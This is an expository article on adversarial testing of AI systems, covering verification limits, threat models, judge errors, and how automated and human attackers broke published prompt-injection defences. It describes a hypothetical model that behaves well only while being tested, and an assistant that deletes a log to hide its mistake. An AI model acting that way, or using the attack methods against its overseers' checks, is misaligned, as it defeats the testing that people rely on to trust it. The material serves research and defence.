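# Adversarial search for AI failures: between average-case testing and worst-case proof

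## Average-case tests, worst-case proofs and the search between them

Adversarial search means deliberately searching for inputs on which an AI system fails. The attacker may be a person who types prompts, a program that adjusts an input step by step, or another AI system trained to find such inputs. Developers use the results to judge whether the system under attack, called the target, is safe enough to release, and many then train the target on the failures they find.

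Much of the method comes from computer vision, where researchers found in the 2010s that tiny, calculated changes to a picture could change a classifier's answer. *Identifying and eliminating bugs in learned predictive models* (Kohli, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2019) shows a picture and a near-copy that differs by at most 0.0078 in any pixel. The same classifier labels the first a three-toed sloth and the second a race car, both with more than 99% confidence. Ordinary testing would almost never find the near-copy.

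The developer of an AI assistant that works on people's computers and must never delete their files can gather three kinds of evidence about whether it will. Average-case evaluation runs the assistant on many ordinary jobs drawn from a fixed distribution and counts deletions. A worst-case guarantee is a mathematical proof that no input in a stated set leads to a deletion. Adversarial search lies between them, and has people or programs try to make the assistant delete something. They will try far stranger inputs than an ordinary test contains, but they will still leave most inputs untried, including those a proof would cover.

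### What a clean test run is worth

Suppose the assistant completes 10,000 independent test jobs and deletes nothing. If it fails on a fraction p of all jobs, the chance of n clean jobs in a row is (1 − p)^n. That chance is 5% when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 20 is about 3. So if n independent tests produce no failures, the failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence, a result known as the rule of three. For the assistant, that means fewer than about 3 deletions per 10,000 jobs.

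The developer promised "never", though, and a rate just under 3 in 10,000 permits a great many deletions once enough people use the product. Evan Hubinger, an AI alignment researcher, worked out how likely at least one failure is over a whole period of use. The calculation starts from a uniform prior, which treats every success rate between 0 and 1 as equally plausible before testing. After n clean trials, Bayes' rule turns this into a distribution bunched up near 1 (a Beta(n+1, 1) distribution). Averaging the chance of m further clean uses over that distribution gives (n+1)/(n+m+1), so the probability of at least one failure in m uses is

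m / (n + m + 1).

With n = 10,000, this comes to about 1% for m = 100, about 50% for m = 10,000 and about 99% for m = 1,000,000. The 99% shows how little assurance the tests provide on their own when uses outnumber them a hundred to one. It is not a forecast, because a uniform prior is pessimistic for a carefully engineered product.

Real damage is less likely if it takes more than one failure. Hubinger estimated that if it takes d failures over the period of use, its probability is roughly the original probability raised to the power d. If backups let a user recover from one deletion but not two, a 1% probability becomes 0.01%. At a million uses the backups hardly help, because the original probability is 99% and its square is still 98%.

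### What the average leaves out

Hubinger and Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, have both criticized average-case evaluation for three reasons: rare failures add up over many uses, the inputs change after release, and a capable system may behave differently when it matters.

By the formula above, to hold the chance of even one deletion at 1%, the developer would have to run about 99 test jobs for every job the assistant will ever do for a customer, which is not feasible for a product with millions of users. Rare failures are often tolerable. For example, a spam filter that errs once in 100,000 messages is a good one. But a good average is not enough for the systems Christiano worried about in 2018, which are powerful and could quickly do irreversible damage if they failed.

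Both calculations also assume that real jobs come from the same distribution as the tests. A developer who tested on tidy office folders has learned little about a photographer's full disk, where deleting something is the obvious way to finish the job. Kohli and colleagues describe agents that navigated three-dimensional mazes as well as people on average, but failed completely on some very simple ones. Random sampling almost never produced those mazes, so the average did not reveal the failures.

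The remaining part of the complaint supposes a system with aims of its own. Hubinger considers a model that behaves well during testing so that its developer will release it, and that looks for signs, such as the date, of whether it is being tested. If the model can tell the difference, passing ten thousand tests is no evidence of how it will behave in real use. Hubinger also worked out the case where the model cannot tell, and fails at random at whatever rate gives it the best chance of passing all n tests and then failing at least once in m uses. The probability of a failure in use is then m/(n+m), practically the same as for a system with no such plan. So the average-case estimate holds even for a deceptive model if tests and real use look exactly alike, but that is hard to achieve when the model is looking for differences.

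Current models show a gap between average and consistent performance even without such scheming. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models 544 questions that people find easy, in families of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, and they solved every family when one success in four tries was enough. When they had to answer every variant correctly on every try, their average fell to 85.8%. Across all 18 models, the gap between the lenient and strict measures ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

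These figures don't measure how often models err in everyday use, because Kelly and colleagues kept a seed question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries. The benchmark is therefore the product of a small search for failures. But the strict measure is the relevant one for a file assistant, because someone who has lost a folder isn't helped if the assistant would have handled the same job safely on three other occasions.

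### What a proof needs, and how far proofs reach

A proof would show that a model meets a stated condition on every input in a given set. It requires a formal specification, which defines the set S of inputs and the condition on the outputs mathematically, and a model tractable enough to reason about. *Training Verified Learners with Learned Verifiers* (Dvijotham, Gowal and colleagues, 2018) uses specifications in which a linear function of the network's outputs must stay at or below zero for every input in S. For an image classifier, S might contain every picture that differs from a given photograph by at most a small amount ε in each pixel, and the condition would be that no wrong label scores higher than the right one.

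A common method passes the whole set through the network at once. Interval bound propagation, the simplest version, starts from the lowest and highest value of each pixel and computes the lowest and highest value that each unit in the next layer could take. If a unit computes 2a − b, with a between 0.9 and 1.1 and b between 0.4 and 0.6, its value lies between 1.2 and 1.8. The verifier repeats this up to the last layer. If every wrong label's highest possible score is below the right label's lowest possible score, the property holds for every picture in S.

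The bounds are safe but loose. Suppose two units always have the same value, between 0 and 1, and a later unit subtracts one from the other. The true result is always 0, but interval arithmetic doesn't track that the two are equal, so it allows anything from −1 to 1. This looseness grows with depth. Better verifiers reduce it by tracking linear relations between units, and by splitting S into pieces and bounding each one separately. The splitting can take exponential time. The exact problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case quickly. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) explains that leading verifiers are therefore usually sound but incomplete, meaning that everything they certify is true but they fail to certify some true claims.

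Researchers have compared their verifiers in a public competition every year since 2020. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that the winning tool settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, 1,982 by proof and 1,182 by finding a counterexample. However, the networks are generally small. Those in a long-standing benchmark for aircraft collision avoidance each have five inputs and about 13,000 parameters. The competition's vision transformers, small relatives of the networks behind today's language models, have 68,000 to 76,000 parameters. Their designers cut layers and attention heads to make verification feasible, and the resulting transformers classify only about 60% of ordinary test pictures correctly. The largest network, an image classifier, has 138 million parameters, but some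 of the properties to be verified for it involve changes to only a single pixel.

Training a network to be provable also lowers its accuracy. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, a network trained to be certifiable classified 83.5% of test pictures correctly. For 66.0% of the pictures, a verifier could prove that the answer was right and would stay right under any pixel changes of up to 2/255. For a network trained for changes of up to 8/255, accuracy was 57.2% and the proven share was 35.5%. Across six such networks, 2,994 of 60,000 verification tasks were still undecided after 1,000 seconds each.

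Verifiers have bugs too. Eight of the thirteen tools in the competition gave at least one incorrect result or omitted a required counterexample. Two researchers had Claude Code, an AI coding program, write the second-place tool over two months, which suggests that progress may speed up. Ladner and colleagues still call neural network verification an open problem.

Proofs about language models cover much less. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes a method that can certify, for GPT-2, that the most likely next token stays the same throughout a small neighbourhood of an input; the test covered 50 samples per neighbourhood size. GPT-2 is a 2019 model with 124 million parameters, and the certificate covers only one token, whereas an assistant might produce thousands of tokens and take dozens of actions before it deletes something. Checking every prompt individually is also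 infeasible, because GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens allows about 10^470 prompts of 100 tokens.

Apart from size, a second obstacle is that language has no obvious counterpart to "every picture within ε". In *Beyond Red-Teaming*, Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by working with a network's internal activations. They studied guardrail classifiers, which screen text for harmful content, and drew boxes around the activations that known toxic texts produce. They then verified only the classifier's final step, where the lowest score in a box is always at a corner that a short formula can find. For all three classifiers, the largest of which was built on Llama-3.1-8B, every configuration of boxes contained points that the classifier would pass as harmless.

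This is weaker evidence of danger than it sounds. A box around scattered points includes a lot of empty space, and Kezins and colleagues cannot turn a point in activation space back into text, so some of these holes may not correspond to any prompt that someone could write.

*Vertex-Softmax* (2026) observes that, at the scale of current language models, the available guarantees cover wrappers around the model, distributions of prompts, or records of its actions, and leave the model's own worst-case behaviour open. Such guarantees can still be useful. A guard outside the file assistant that blocks every delete command gives a worst-case guarantee about delete commands, but it won't stop the assistant from overwriting a file with blank text unless its specification also covers overwriting. Other work, including *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026), seeks rigorous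 bounds on the probability of rare unsafe behaviour.

### Searching for the worst case

Adversarial search gives up the claim about every input and goes looking for the bad ones. Write f(x) for what the system does on input x, and harm(f(x)) for a score that rises above zero when the outcome counts as a failure. The attacker looks for the x in S that maximises harm(f(x)). What belongs in S depends on the threat model, an account of what the attacker knows, may change and may spend. Dvijotham and colleagues write verification as the same maximisation, and the two methods approach the answer from opposite sides:

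largest harm found by search ≤ true maximum over S ≤ bound established by proof.

The system can fail if the left-hand figure is above zero, and it cannot fail on any input in S if the right-hand figure is zero or less. For a large language model, the right-hand figure is usually missing or too loose to use, so the developer has only the left-hand one.

One prompt that makes the assistant delete a folder therefore disproves the claim that it never does so. A month of searching without finding such a prompt is evidence that failures are rare or hard to reach, but there could still be many of them. Kezins and colleagues make the same point about red-teaming, in which testers play the attacker. They write that it establishes "only the absence of attacks tried, not the absence of attacks possible".

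The value of a search that finds no failures depends mostly on how good the searcher is. Kohli and colleagues recall that many image classifiers looked robust under weak attacks but scored essentially 0% under stronger ones. A good attacker can also be far more efficient than random testing. In experiments with agents trained by trial and error, their group built an attacker that learned from experience which situations were most likely to cause a failure and concentrated the tests there. It took minutes to find failures that random tests would have taken days to find or would have missed.

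Christiano nonetheless doubts that any attacker can be thorough enough. The world after release is far more complex than any training or testing procedure, so it may well expose failures that the attacker cannot find. He gave a simple model of this in 2018. Suppose the Nth failure takes 2^N seconds to find. A search that runs for a year, about 31.5 million seconds, reaches the 24th failure, and a thousand such searches in parallel find only ten more. If a million copies of the assistant work for a year after release, and each second of use explores as much as a second of search, their users will reach the 44th.

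The 2^N is an illustration, and nobody has measured it. Ordinary users are not trying to lose their files, so a second of use probably explores less than a second of determined attack. But real use also produces situations that no tester could have constructed, even with extra computing time. Christiano proposes making the attacker's job easier, for instance by letting it describe a situation it cannot build, which is the idea behind relaxed adversarial training. Christiano also allows the system to make honest mistakes, as long as it never uses its abilities for something actively harmful. Even that lower standard may be harder to demonstrate than to meet, since an attacker could find every failure and still have no way of showing that none remained.

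## Defining a failure and what the attacker may do

Before anyone can search for a counterexample to the claim that the file assistant is safe, its developer has to decide what counts as a failure, which inputs the attacker may use, how much of the model the attacker can see, how many attempts the attacker gets, and who or what judges whether an attempt succeeded. These choices can change whether the same assistant passes or fails.

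*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) formalizes these choices as a threat model with three parts. A criterion s gives the correct verdict on every output. A distribution D covers the attacker's possible goals, such as "delete the tax folder". A set of conditions C covers the attacker's resources, information and restrictions. The experimenter sees only the verdicts of a judge J, which is separate from the threat model and stands in for s, often badly.

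### Which failures count

Christiano separates benign failures from malign ones. In a benign failure, the system meets a situation it cannot handle and performs badly, or an outsider exploits its confusion. In a malign failure, it stays competent but pursues a goal nobody intended. If the assistant wipes a folder because it misread an ambiguous name, the failure is benign, however serious the loss, but deleting the log of that mistake to hide it would be malign. Christiano doubts that anyone can eliminate benign failures in the worst case, but hopes that malign ones are rarer and avoidable.

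The line between benign and malign failures can blur. If a system guesses what its user wants, then searches over all possible plans for the one that best fits the guess, a small error in the guess can direct a lot of competent planning at the wrong target. Prompt injection, such as hidden text on a web page that tricks the assistant into deleting a folder, causes a benign failure in Christiano's sense, so a developer who has searched only for prompt injections has learned little about malign failures.

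Christiano's lower standard, "acceptability", allows honest mistakes. Doing nothing of interest also counts as acceptable. Hubinger's essay *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* quotes two conditions for the standard. The first is that a model that always behaves acceptably and also performs well on average should be good enough for its developer, which rules out standards so lax that a catastrophe would meet them. The second is that requiring acceptable behaviour every time should not make a hard task much harder, which rules out standards such as "never makes an error".

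"Never deletes a file" does badly on the second condition, because people ask assistants to clear out their disks. "Never deletes a file outside the folder the user named, unless the user confirms" does better, because an assistant in doubt can always ask or stop. This rule is stricter than acceptability in one way, because it counts accidents as failures, but a program can check it by comparing the disk before and after each job. A judge would have to work out why the model deleted a file to tell an honest mistake from a malign deletion, and Christiano's hopes for doing that depend on an overseer considerably smarter than the model.

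### What the attacker may see and spend

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) distinguish three levels of access in *The Attacker Moves Second*. A white-box attacker has the model's weights and internal states, and can compute gradients, which show how a small change to the input would change the output. A black-box attacker with output scores sees the probability the model gave each possible token, and so can tell whether a failed attempt came close. A text-only attacker sees only the final answer. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) used text-only access, on the grounds that an outsider probing a released model has no more than that.

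The attacker's knowledge of the defence also affects how often an attack succeeds. Nasr and colleagues attacked MELON, a defence that runs the model a second time with a harmless dummy request and raises an alarm if the model takes the same actions again. Their automated attack succeeded 76% of the time when the attacker knew nothing about this design, and 95% when the attacker knew it.

Researchers disagree about how much to limit an attacker's resources, partly because they ask different questions. Nasr and colleagues set no tight limit on computing power because they want to know whether a defence works at all. In their view, a defence that can be broken in a day on a cluster of graphics processors is not secure in the way that good encryption is. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026) considers attackers who copy a model by training another one on its answers. It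 limits the number of queries and of distinct prompts, but not computation on the attacker's own machines, since a provider can control only the access it sells.

A success rate means very little unless the number of attempts is stated. Chouldechova and colleagues examined an earlier comparison in which one attack scored 89% and another 31%. The first attack could succeed on any of 392 sampled responses per goal, while the second had only one. An attack that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 independent attempts.

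The claim should also identify the attacker. The red-team study of Anthropic's models tested Fable 5 in one round and Fable 5.1 some months later, with a newer language model writing the attacks in the second round. As the study points out, any difference between the two results could therefore come from the target or the attacker.

### Strict and loose threat models

Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) observe in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* that research on language models almost always lets the attacker use any text, and has no equivalent of the pixel limits used for images. Someone therefore has to decide what limits, if any, to set.

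OpenAI did so for GPT-Red, a model that it trained to find prompt injections. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) let the attacker change one tool response, such as a single search result, or a small number of unprivileged files. The attacker may not change privileged files, such as the one that holds a user's standing instructions, and it can query the target only a limited number of times. Programs and language models check each attack against the rules, and an invalid attack earns no reward. One of the attacker's goals is to make the target delete a directory, which is close to the file assistant's case.

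These rules strictly limit what the attacker may edit but are looser about what it may know. After a query, GPT-Red is sometimes given the target's full record of actions, and often the token probabilities. A stranger who plants text on a web page would normally have neither. This combination makes sense for a company that wants to find weaknesses before strangers do.

A failure found under strict rules is hard to dismiss because a real attacker could have caused it. Looser rules turn up more failures, but developers can object that the cases are contrived. Suppose the attacker is allowed to rewrite the operator's instructions and adds that the disk holds only temporary files, and the model then wipes a folder. The developer can fairly answer that no outsider can edit those instructions and that a careful human assistant might have done the same. This answer is weaker when the concern is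 malign failure, because an artificial situation may still reveal how a model would act in a real one that testers cannot build. The same dispute arises in alignment audits.

The set notation helps here. If S_strict lies inside S_loose, then

largest harm over S_strict ≤ largest harm over S_loose.

Any failure under the strict rules is thus also a failure under the loose ones. A tester who wants to prove that a problem is real therefore does better with strict rules, while a developer who wants to claim that there is none does better with loose rules, since ruling out failures under those rules them out under the strict ones too. The developer's wider claim is harder to support, though, because the same amount of searching covers a smaller share of a larger set. Rando and colleagues ask researchers to say whether they are studying a real-world vulnerability or trying to advance scientific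 understanding, and ask readers to judge the work by that aim. For advancing scientific understanding, they prefer narrow, formal problems, even artificial ones, on which progress is measurable.

### How judges go wrong

A search can produce thousands of outputs, and a classifier or another language model usually judges which of them are failures. An attacker rewarded according to the judge's verdict will tend to drift towards outputs that the judge misclassifies.

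Ambiguous rules make this easy. If any harmful text in the output counts as a success, the attacker can put the harmful text in the prompt and ask the model to repeat or translate it, which gives the user nothing new. Wallace and colleagues reject such attacks, along with conversations that no plausible user would have. The test prompts may also be flawed. Chouldechova and colleagues found a request for tips on using adult dating apps among 160 supposedly harmful prompts from an earlier study. They judged that compliance would clearly break OpenAI's policy for only one of ten prompts about political activities.

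Other outputs look harmful but are useless. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that agrees to explain how to make a bomb and then provides a sauce recipe.

Attackers can also fool the judge directly. The survey *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes tests of 15 attack methods on 12 judge models. The models were broadly vulnerable, and changing a judge's prompt template could shift its robustness by as much as 40 percentage points. Rando and colleagues describe an extreme case in which a defence filters outputs with the same judge that later grades it, and so gets a perfect score whatever it lets through. Partly for such reasons, Nasr and colleagues checked all their successful attacks by hand.

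Chouldechova and colleagues show how judge errors change a reported success rate. Let α be the true rate, TPR the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and FPR the share of failed attacks that it wrongly counts as successes. For single attempts, the expected reported rate is

TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α).

In their example, two systems both have a true rate of 50%, and the judge is right 80% of the time on each. The reported rates are nevertheless 60% and 46%, because the judge's mistakes are mostly false positives on the first system and mostly false negatives on the second. The distortion is worse when failures are rare. If α is 1%, TPR is 90% and FPR is 5%, the reported rate is nearly 6%, and about 85% of the reported successes are false.

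Repeated attempts produce more false alarms. A judge with a false positive rate of 0.1% will almost certainly flag at least one of 10,000 independent harmless outputs. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found this effect in Best-of-N, an attack that tries many random variations of a request. In one comparison, Best-of-N had the highest reported success rate of the attacks tested, but the lowest after the researchers multiplied each rate by the share of flagged outputs that people also considered harmful.

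The same study collected human labels for 6,642 outputs from four open-weight models, and people rated only 1,437 of them as harmful. On a balanced selection, four widely used judges did little better than chance. Judges could be more accurate on a broader set of outputs, because the study included only those that another automated judge had already flagged, which left out plain refusals that are easy to classify.

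### Eight judges on the same outputs

Wan and colleagues measured how much the choice of judge matters. They first reviewed 76 papers on red-teaming language models. Only five developed their own definition of harm, and 23 gave none. Most of the others borrowed a definition from earlier work or relied on whatever model did the judging.

They then held the outputs fixed and changed only the judge. They put 520 harmful requests to two models from Meta, Llama-2-7B-chat and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, under two attacks, which gave 2,080 responses. One attack, GCG, appends an optimised string of characters to the request. The other alters the model's internal activations to suppress refusals. Eight judges classified every response: a search for refusal phrases, three safety classifiers, and GPT-4o with four different sets of instructions. Wan also labelled the 1,040 GCG responses by hand, using a criterion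 fixed in advance, and counted 48 as successes. Six of the nine sets of verdicts on GCG were as follows.

| Judge | Success rate, Llama-2 | Success rate, Llama-3 | Successes missed (of 48) | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels | 4.2% | 5.0% | – | – |
| Refusal phrases | 6.7% | 6.3% | 7 | 27 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 6.7% | 5.8% | 3 | 20 |
| HarmBench classifier | 4.4% | 1.9% | 21 | 6 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 3.5% | 7.7% | 35 | 45 |
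| GPT-4o, yes/no with stated criteria | 4.4% | 4.6% | 9 | 8 |

The human labels show almost no difference between the two models, but a researcher using the HarmBench classifier would conclude that Llama-3 is more robust, and one using OpenAI Moderation would conclude that it is less robust. The HarmBench classifier missed 16 successful attacks on Llama-3, 14 of them requests for misinformation such as fake news. OpenAI Moderation wrongly flagged 34 of Llama-3's responses, 32 of them refusals, most of which mentioned bombs or weapons. Only the gap measured with OpenAI Moderation remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

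The success rate also depends on the cutoff. One GPT-4o judge rated harm from 1 to 5. The success rate was 4.6% when scores of 3 or more counted as successes and 1.3% when only a 5 did.

The activation attack had a much higher success rate than GCG under all eight judges, although the gap ranged from 58 to 91 percentage points. All eight gave the same label to 928 of the 1,040 GCG responses. The other 112 included 39 of the 48 responses that humans had labelled as successes, so the judges disagreed mostly about the responses that determine GCG's success rate.

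The models are old, the GCG attack ran with less computation than usual, and the human labels come from one person. Even human labels depend on the criterion chosen. Wan counted fake news as a success only if it could plausibly cause harm, whereas the labellers for *A Coin Flip for Safety* could count an output as harmful if it was an attempt to comply, even if the instructions in it would not work.

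### One claim, written twice

The developer of the file assistant might publish this after a month of testing:

> Our red team could not make the assistant delete anything important, so it is safe against prompt injection.

A critic who got it to delete a folder of holiday photographs would learn that the photographs were not important, or that nobody had promised anything about email attachments. A better version leaves less room for that:

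> No text that an outsider puts in one web page or email makes version 3 of the assistant delete or overwrite a file outside the folder the user named without the user's confirmation. We tested this claim on 500 jobs. The attackers were ten professional testers who knew our defences, saw only the assistant's text and actions, and made 200 attempts per job. A program compared the disk before and after each attempt. Two people reviewed every change it flagged, plus 1,000 randomly chosen attempts in which it flagged nothing. We found no violations.

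An attack that needs two web pages would not refute this claim, and the developer would have to run another search to find out whether such an attack exists.

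## Running the search: people, gradients, sampling and trained attackers

Suppose the developer runs another search and this time lets the attacker plant text in two web pages. Whether the attacker is a person, a short program or a language model, it follows the same loop, which Nasr and colleagues divide into four steps. The attacker proposes candidate inputs, scores each one by how close it came to causing a deletion, selects the most promising, and updates how it proposes inputs before the next round.

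If the attacker's score records only whether a file disappeared, the attacker learns almost nothing before its first success, and the search is little better than random. A more useful score gives partial credit, for instance when the assistant opens the right folder but then asks for confirmation.

A static attack uses inputs fixed in advance, usually prompts that worked on earlier models, whereas an adaptive attack is tailored to the defence being tested.

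### Following gradients

The loop is cheapest when the input is a picture and the attacker has the classifier's weights. Let L(x, y) be the classifier's loss on picture x with correct label y, a number that grows as the classifier gives the correct label less probability. The gradient of L shows, for every pixel, whether brightening it slightly would raise or lower the loss. Projected gradient descent (PGD) starts from the original picture, or from a random point near it, and repeats one update:

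xₜ₊₁ = Proj(xₜ + α · sign(∇L(xₜ, y)))

The sign function moves every pixel by the same amount α, in whichever direction raises the loss. Proj then moves any pixel that is more than ε from its original value back to that limit. With ε = 0.1 and α = 0.01, on a scale from 0 for black to 1 for white, a pixel that starts at 0.50 can reach 0.60 in ten steps but no higher.

The tutorial *From adversarial examples to training robust models* implements this in about a dozen lines of code and runs it on a small classifier of handwritten digits. The classifier gets about 1% of ordinary test pictures wrong, which rises to 71% after 20 steps of PGD with the settings above. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) calls PGD the standard benchmark attack for evaluating defences. PGD needs the model's weights, finds only failures close to the starting picture, and can miss even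 those when the gradient is misleading.

The update step doesn't work on text, because words can't be changed by small amounts the way a pixel's brightness can. No word lies 1% of the way from "keep" to "delete". The attacker can follow the gradient through the vectors that represent tokens inside the model, but must then round the result to a real token, which may have a quite different effect. The goal is also hard to define, because many different answers would count as a failure.

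Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023), in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, simplified the goal by forcing only the first few tokens of a harmful answer, having found that a model that begins such an answer tends to continue it. If those tokens are t₁ to tₖ, the attacker looks for the input x that minimises

−[log p(t₁ | x) + log p(t₂ | x, t₁) + … + log p(tₖ | x, t₁, …, tₖ₋₁)].

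GCG, the suffix attack that Wan and colleagues used, minimises this loss by swapping tokens in the suffix. It uses the gradient to shortlist replacements, runs the model on a batch of them and keeps the best. According to Nasr and colleagues, the original version takes 500 steps with 512 queries each, or 256,000 in total, for a suffix of 20 tokens. By comparison, the attack on the digit classifier took 20 steps per picture.

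Weak attacks on text can easily make a model look robust. Carlini and colleagues tried two earlier attacks on Vicuna, a chat model with safety training. Even with the attacker's text in the more favourable position, the attacks succeeded only 8% and 1% of the time. However, they also failed in cases where brute force had shown that a working input existed. When a model accepted pictures as well as text, altering the picture easily produced harmful output.

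### People

Simple programs are far better than people at finding failures in image classifiers, but Nasr and colleagues observed in 2025 that expert humans routinely outperformed the programs on language models.

An online competition offered $20,000 in prizes and drew more than 500 participants to 40 challenges. Participants wrote text for an AI agent to come across during a job, watched the agent's reasoning and tool calls, and tried again. They did not know which model they were attacking or whether it had a defence. Shorter attacks earned more points, so participants had a reason to keep working on attacks that had already succeeded. Between them, they beat all 40 challenges.

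Human attackers don't need access to a model's weights or probabilities, and they can invent a pretext to suit the situation. But they are slow and expensive, and their skill and effort vary widely. Against MELON, the defence that runs a model a second time with a dummy request, at most 2.4% of submissions succeeded on any of the six models in the competition. A small team that gave up after a few dozen attempts could well have reported that the defence worked.

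### Attackers that refine, evolve and learn

A language model can write the attacks instead. In PAIR, an early method, an attacker model writes a prompt, reads the target's answer and writes an improved prompt. TAP searches a tree of prompt variations and drops the weak branches, and Crescendo gradually escalates its requests within one conversation. All three can work with text-only access to the target and cost little more than the fees for running the models.

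*Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026), a benchmark presented at the machine learning conference ICML, measured how much such an attacker gains from feedback. In one of its 21 scenarios, a coding assistant must keep a previous user's password secret. In another, an assistant that decides on submitted papers must not be swayed by a forged instruction in an author's rebuttal. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each played both attacker and target, with five contests per scenario and pairing, or 945 contests in total. The attacker remembered earlier rounds, but the target did not.

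In the first round, the attackers succeeded 0% of the time against Opus and GPT-5.4 and 1% against Gemini. Within 15 rounds, those rates rose to 7.9%, 9.5% and 16.8%. Some of this rise could come simply from having more attempts, so Jain and colleagues ran a control on three of the scenarios. With 15 attempts each, an attacker that could see its earlier attempts and the replies succeeded in 13 of 36 contests, while one that had no memory of its attempts succeeded in none.

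The measured success rate also depends on the attacker. Opus won 53 of its 315 contests as attacker and GPT-5.4 won 17, so a developer who used only GPT-5.4 would have reported a success rate of about 5% instead of 17%. Against each target, the three attackers together found 1.7 to 2.2 times as many distinct successful inputs as the best one alone, at three times the cost. Jain and colleagues point out that attacker models may refuse to write some attacks that human testers would try.

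Evolutionary search keeps a population of attacks. In Nasr and colleagues' version, a database groups attack texts by length and diversity and keeps the best in each group, so that one successful style does not crowd out the rest. In each round, Gemini 2.5 Pro uses a selection of past attempts and their results to write eight new ones, and a critic model scores every outcome from 1 to 10. The median successful search took 13 queries against Gemini 2.5 Pro without any defence, and 110 against the hardest combination of model and defence.

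This method adapts known tricks to new situations quickly but is less good at finding new ones. Nasr and colleagues noticed no completely new strategy. Most runs stopped improving after 100 to 200 queries, although the limit was 800. Results also varied a lot between runs, so a single failed run is weak evidence that no attack would work.

Reinforcement learning changes the attacker model itself. Nasr and colleagues started with a model that had no safety training and gave it the methods section of each defence's paper. In each session, the model had five attempts and saw the target's response and a score after each one. After 32 sessions on the same task, the training algorithm GRPO adjusted the model's weights to make the more successful kinds of attack more likely. Against Data Sentinel, a defence described below, the attacker failed at first. Midway through training, it found a few partially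 successful attacks and quickly refined them into one that exploited specific details of the defence.

Such training needs an attacker model whose weights the developer can change, many queries, and a numerical score. Nasr and colleagues computed their score partly from the target model's token probabilities. Against one defence, the attacker exploited a flaw in the score by repeating the target phrase many times. This made the target model more likely to echo the phrase but revealed little about the defence. A later section explains how OpenAI trained GPT-Red alongside its targets.

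### Defences that looked strong

Image researchers had already learned not to trust weak attacks. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from a single conference that supposedly withstood an attacker with full access. Seven of them relied on spoiling the gradient. Some added a processing step with no usable gradient, some randomised the input or the network, and others made the computation so long that the gradient vanished or exploded. Ordinary gradient attacks then failed, even though images that fooled the network still existed.

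If a processing step has no gradient, the attacker can run it normally but replace it with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient. If the defence is random, the attacker can average the gradient over many random draws. Athalye and colleagues used such methods to break six of the seven defences completely and the seventh partly.

By 2020, almost all new image defences came with adaptive tests. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) still broke all thirteen defences they selected, using only well-known tools. The defences' designers had often reused an attack that beat an earlier defence without adapting it to their own. Some of their attacks also optimised a loss that was a poor proxy for success, so they could have failed even with a perfect optimiser.

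Researchers working on language models then repeated the older mistake. Most designers tested their defences on fixed lists of prompts or ran a generic attack with a small budget, which Nasr and colleagues judged worse than the testing of image-model defences a decade earlier. They attacked twelve published defences. For most of these, the designers had reported attack success rates near zero. Their best automated results were as follows.

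| Defence | How it works | Attack | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks trusted text with delimiters | Evolutionary | 99% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after untrusted text | Evolutionary | 95% |
| RPO | Adds an optimised protective prompt | Reinforcement learning | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model on attacks | Reinforcement learning | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains the model on attacks | Reinforcement learning | 100% |
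| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on attacks | Evolutionary | 96% |
| Protect AI | Screens text with a classifier | Evolutionary | 90% |
| PromptGuard | Screens text with a classifier | Evolutionary | 94% |
| PIGuard | Screens text with a classifier | Evolutionary | 71% |
| Model Armor | Screens text with a proprietary detector | Evolutionary | 90% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the text disrupts a secret dummy task | Reinforcement learning | over 80% |
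| MELON | Repeats the run with a dummy request | Evolutionary | 95% |

The evolutionary attacks ran against Gemini 2.5 Pro with the defence added, with two exceptions. MetaSecAlign is itself a model, and the MELON figure is for Llama 3.3 and an attacker who knew the defence's design. The Data Sentinel figure is how accurately the hijacked model performed the attacker's task. Because the benchmarks differ, the rates can't be used to rank the defences.

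MetaSecAlign had reported a 2% success rate for static attacks on the benchmark where the adaptive attack reached 96%. PIGuard was the most resistant filter, but Gemini 2.5 Pro completed only 39% of ordinary tasks with it, compared with 74% without it. The static attack never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini with no added defence, whereas the evolutionary search succeeded 75% of the time. A designer who added a useless defence to GPT-5 Mini and tested it with the static attack would therefore have seen no successful attacks.

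Some combinations of model and defense were more resistant. The attack success rate against GPT-5 Mini was 47% with Spotlighting, compared with 75% without it. Nasr and colleagues believe a larger budget would overcome this resistance too, but they did not show it.

People and the evolutionary search both attempted 29 combinations of task, model and defence. The search succeeded in 69% of them and people collectively in 100%. This partly compares one attacker with a crowd, since up to about 500 people tried each combination and the search had a single run of at most 800 queries. Three people attempted all 29. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the search. The result therefore shows that the program missed failures that people found, but not that a typical tester is better than a program.

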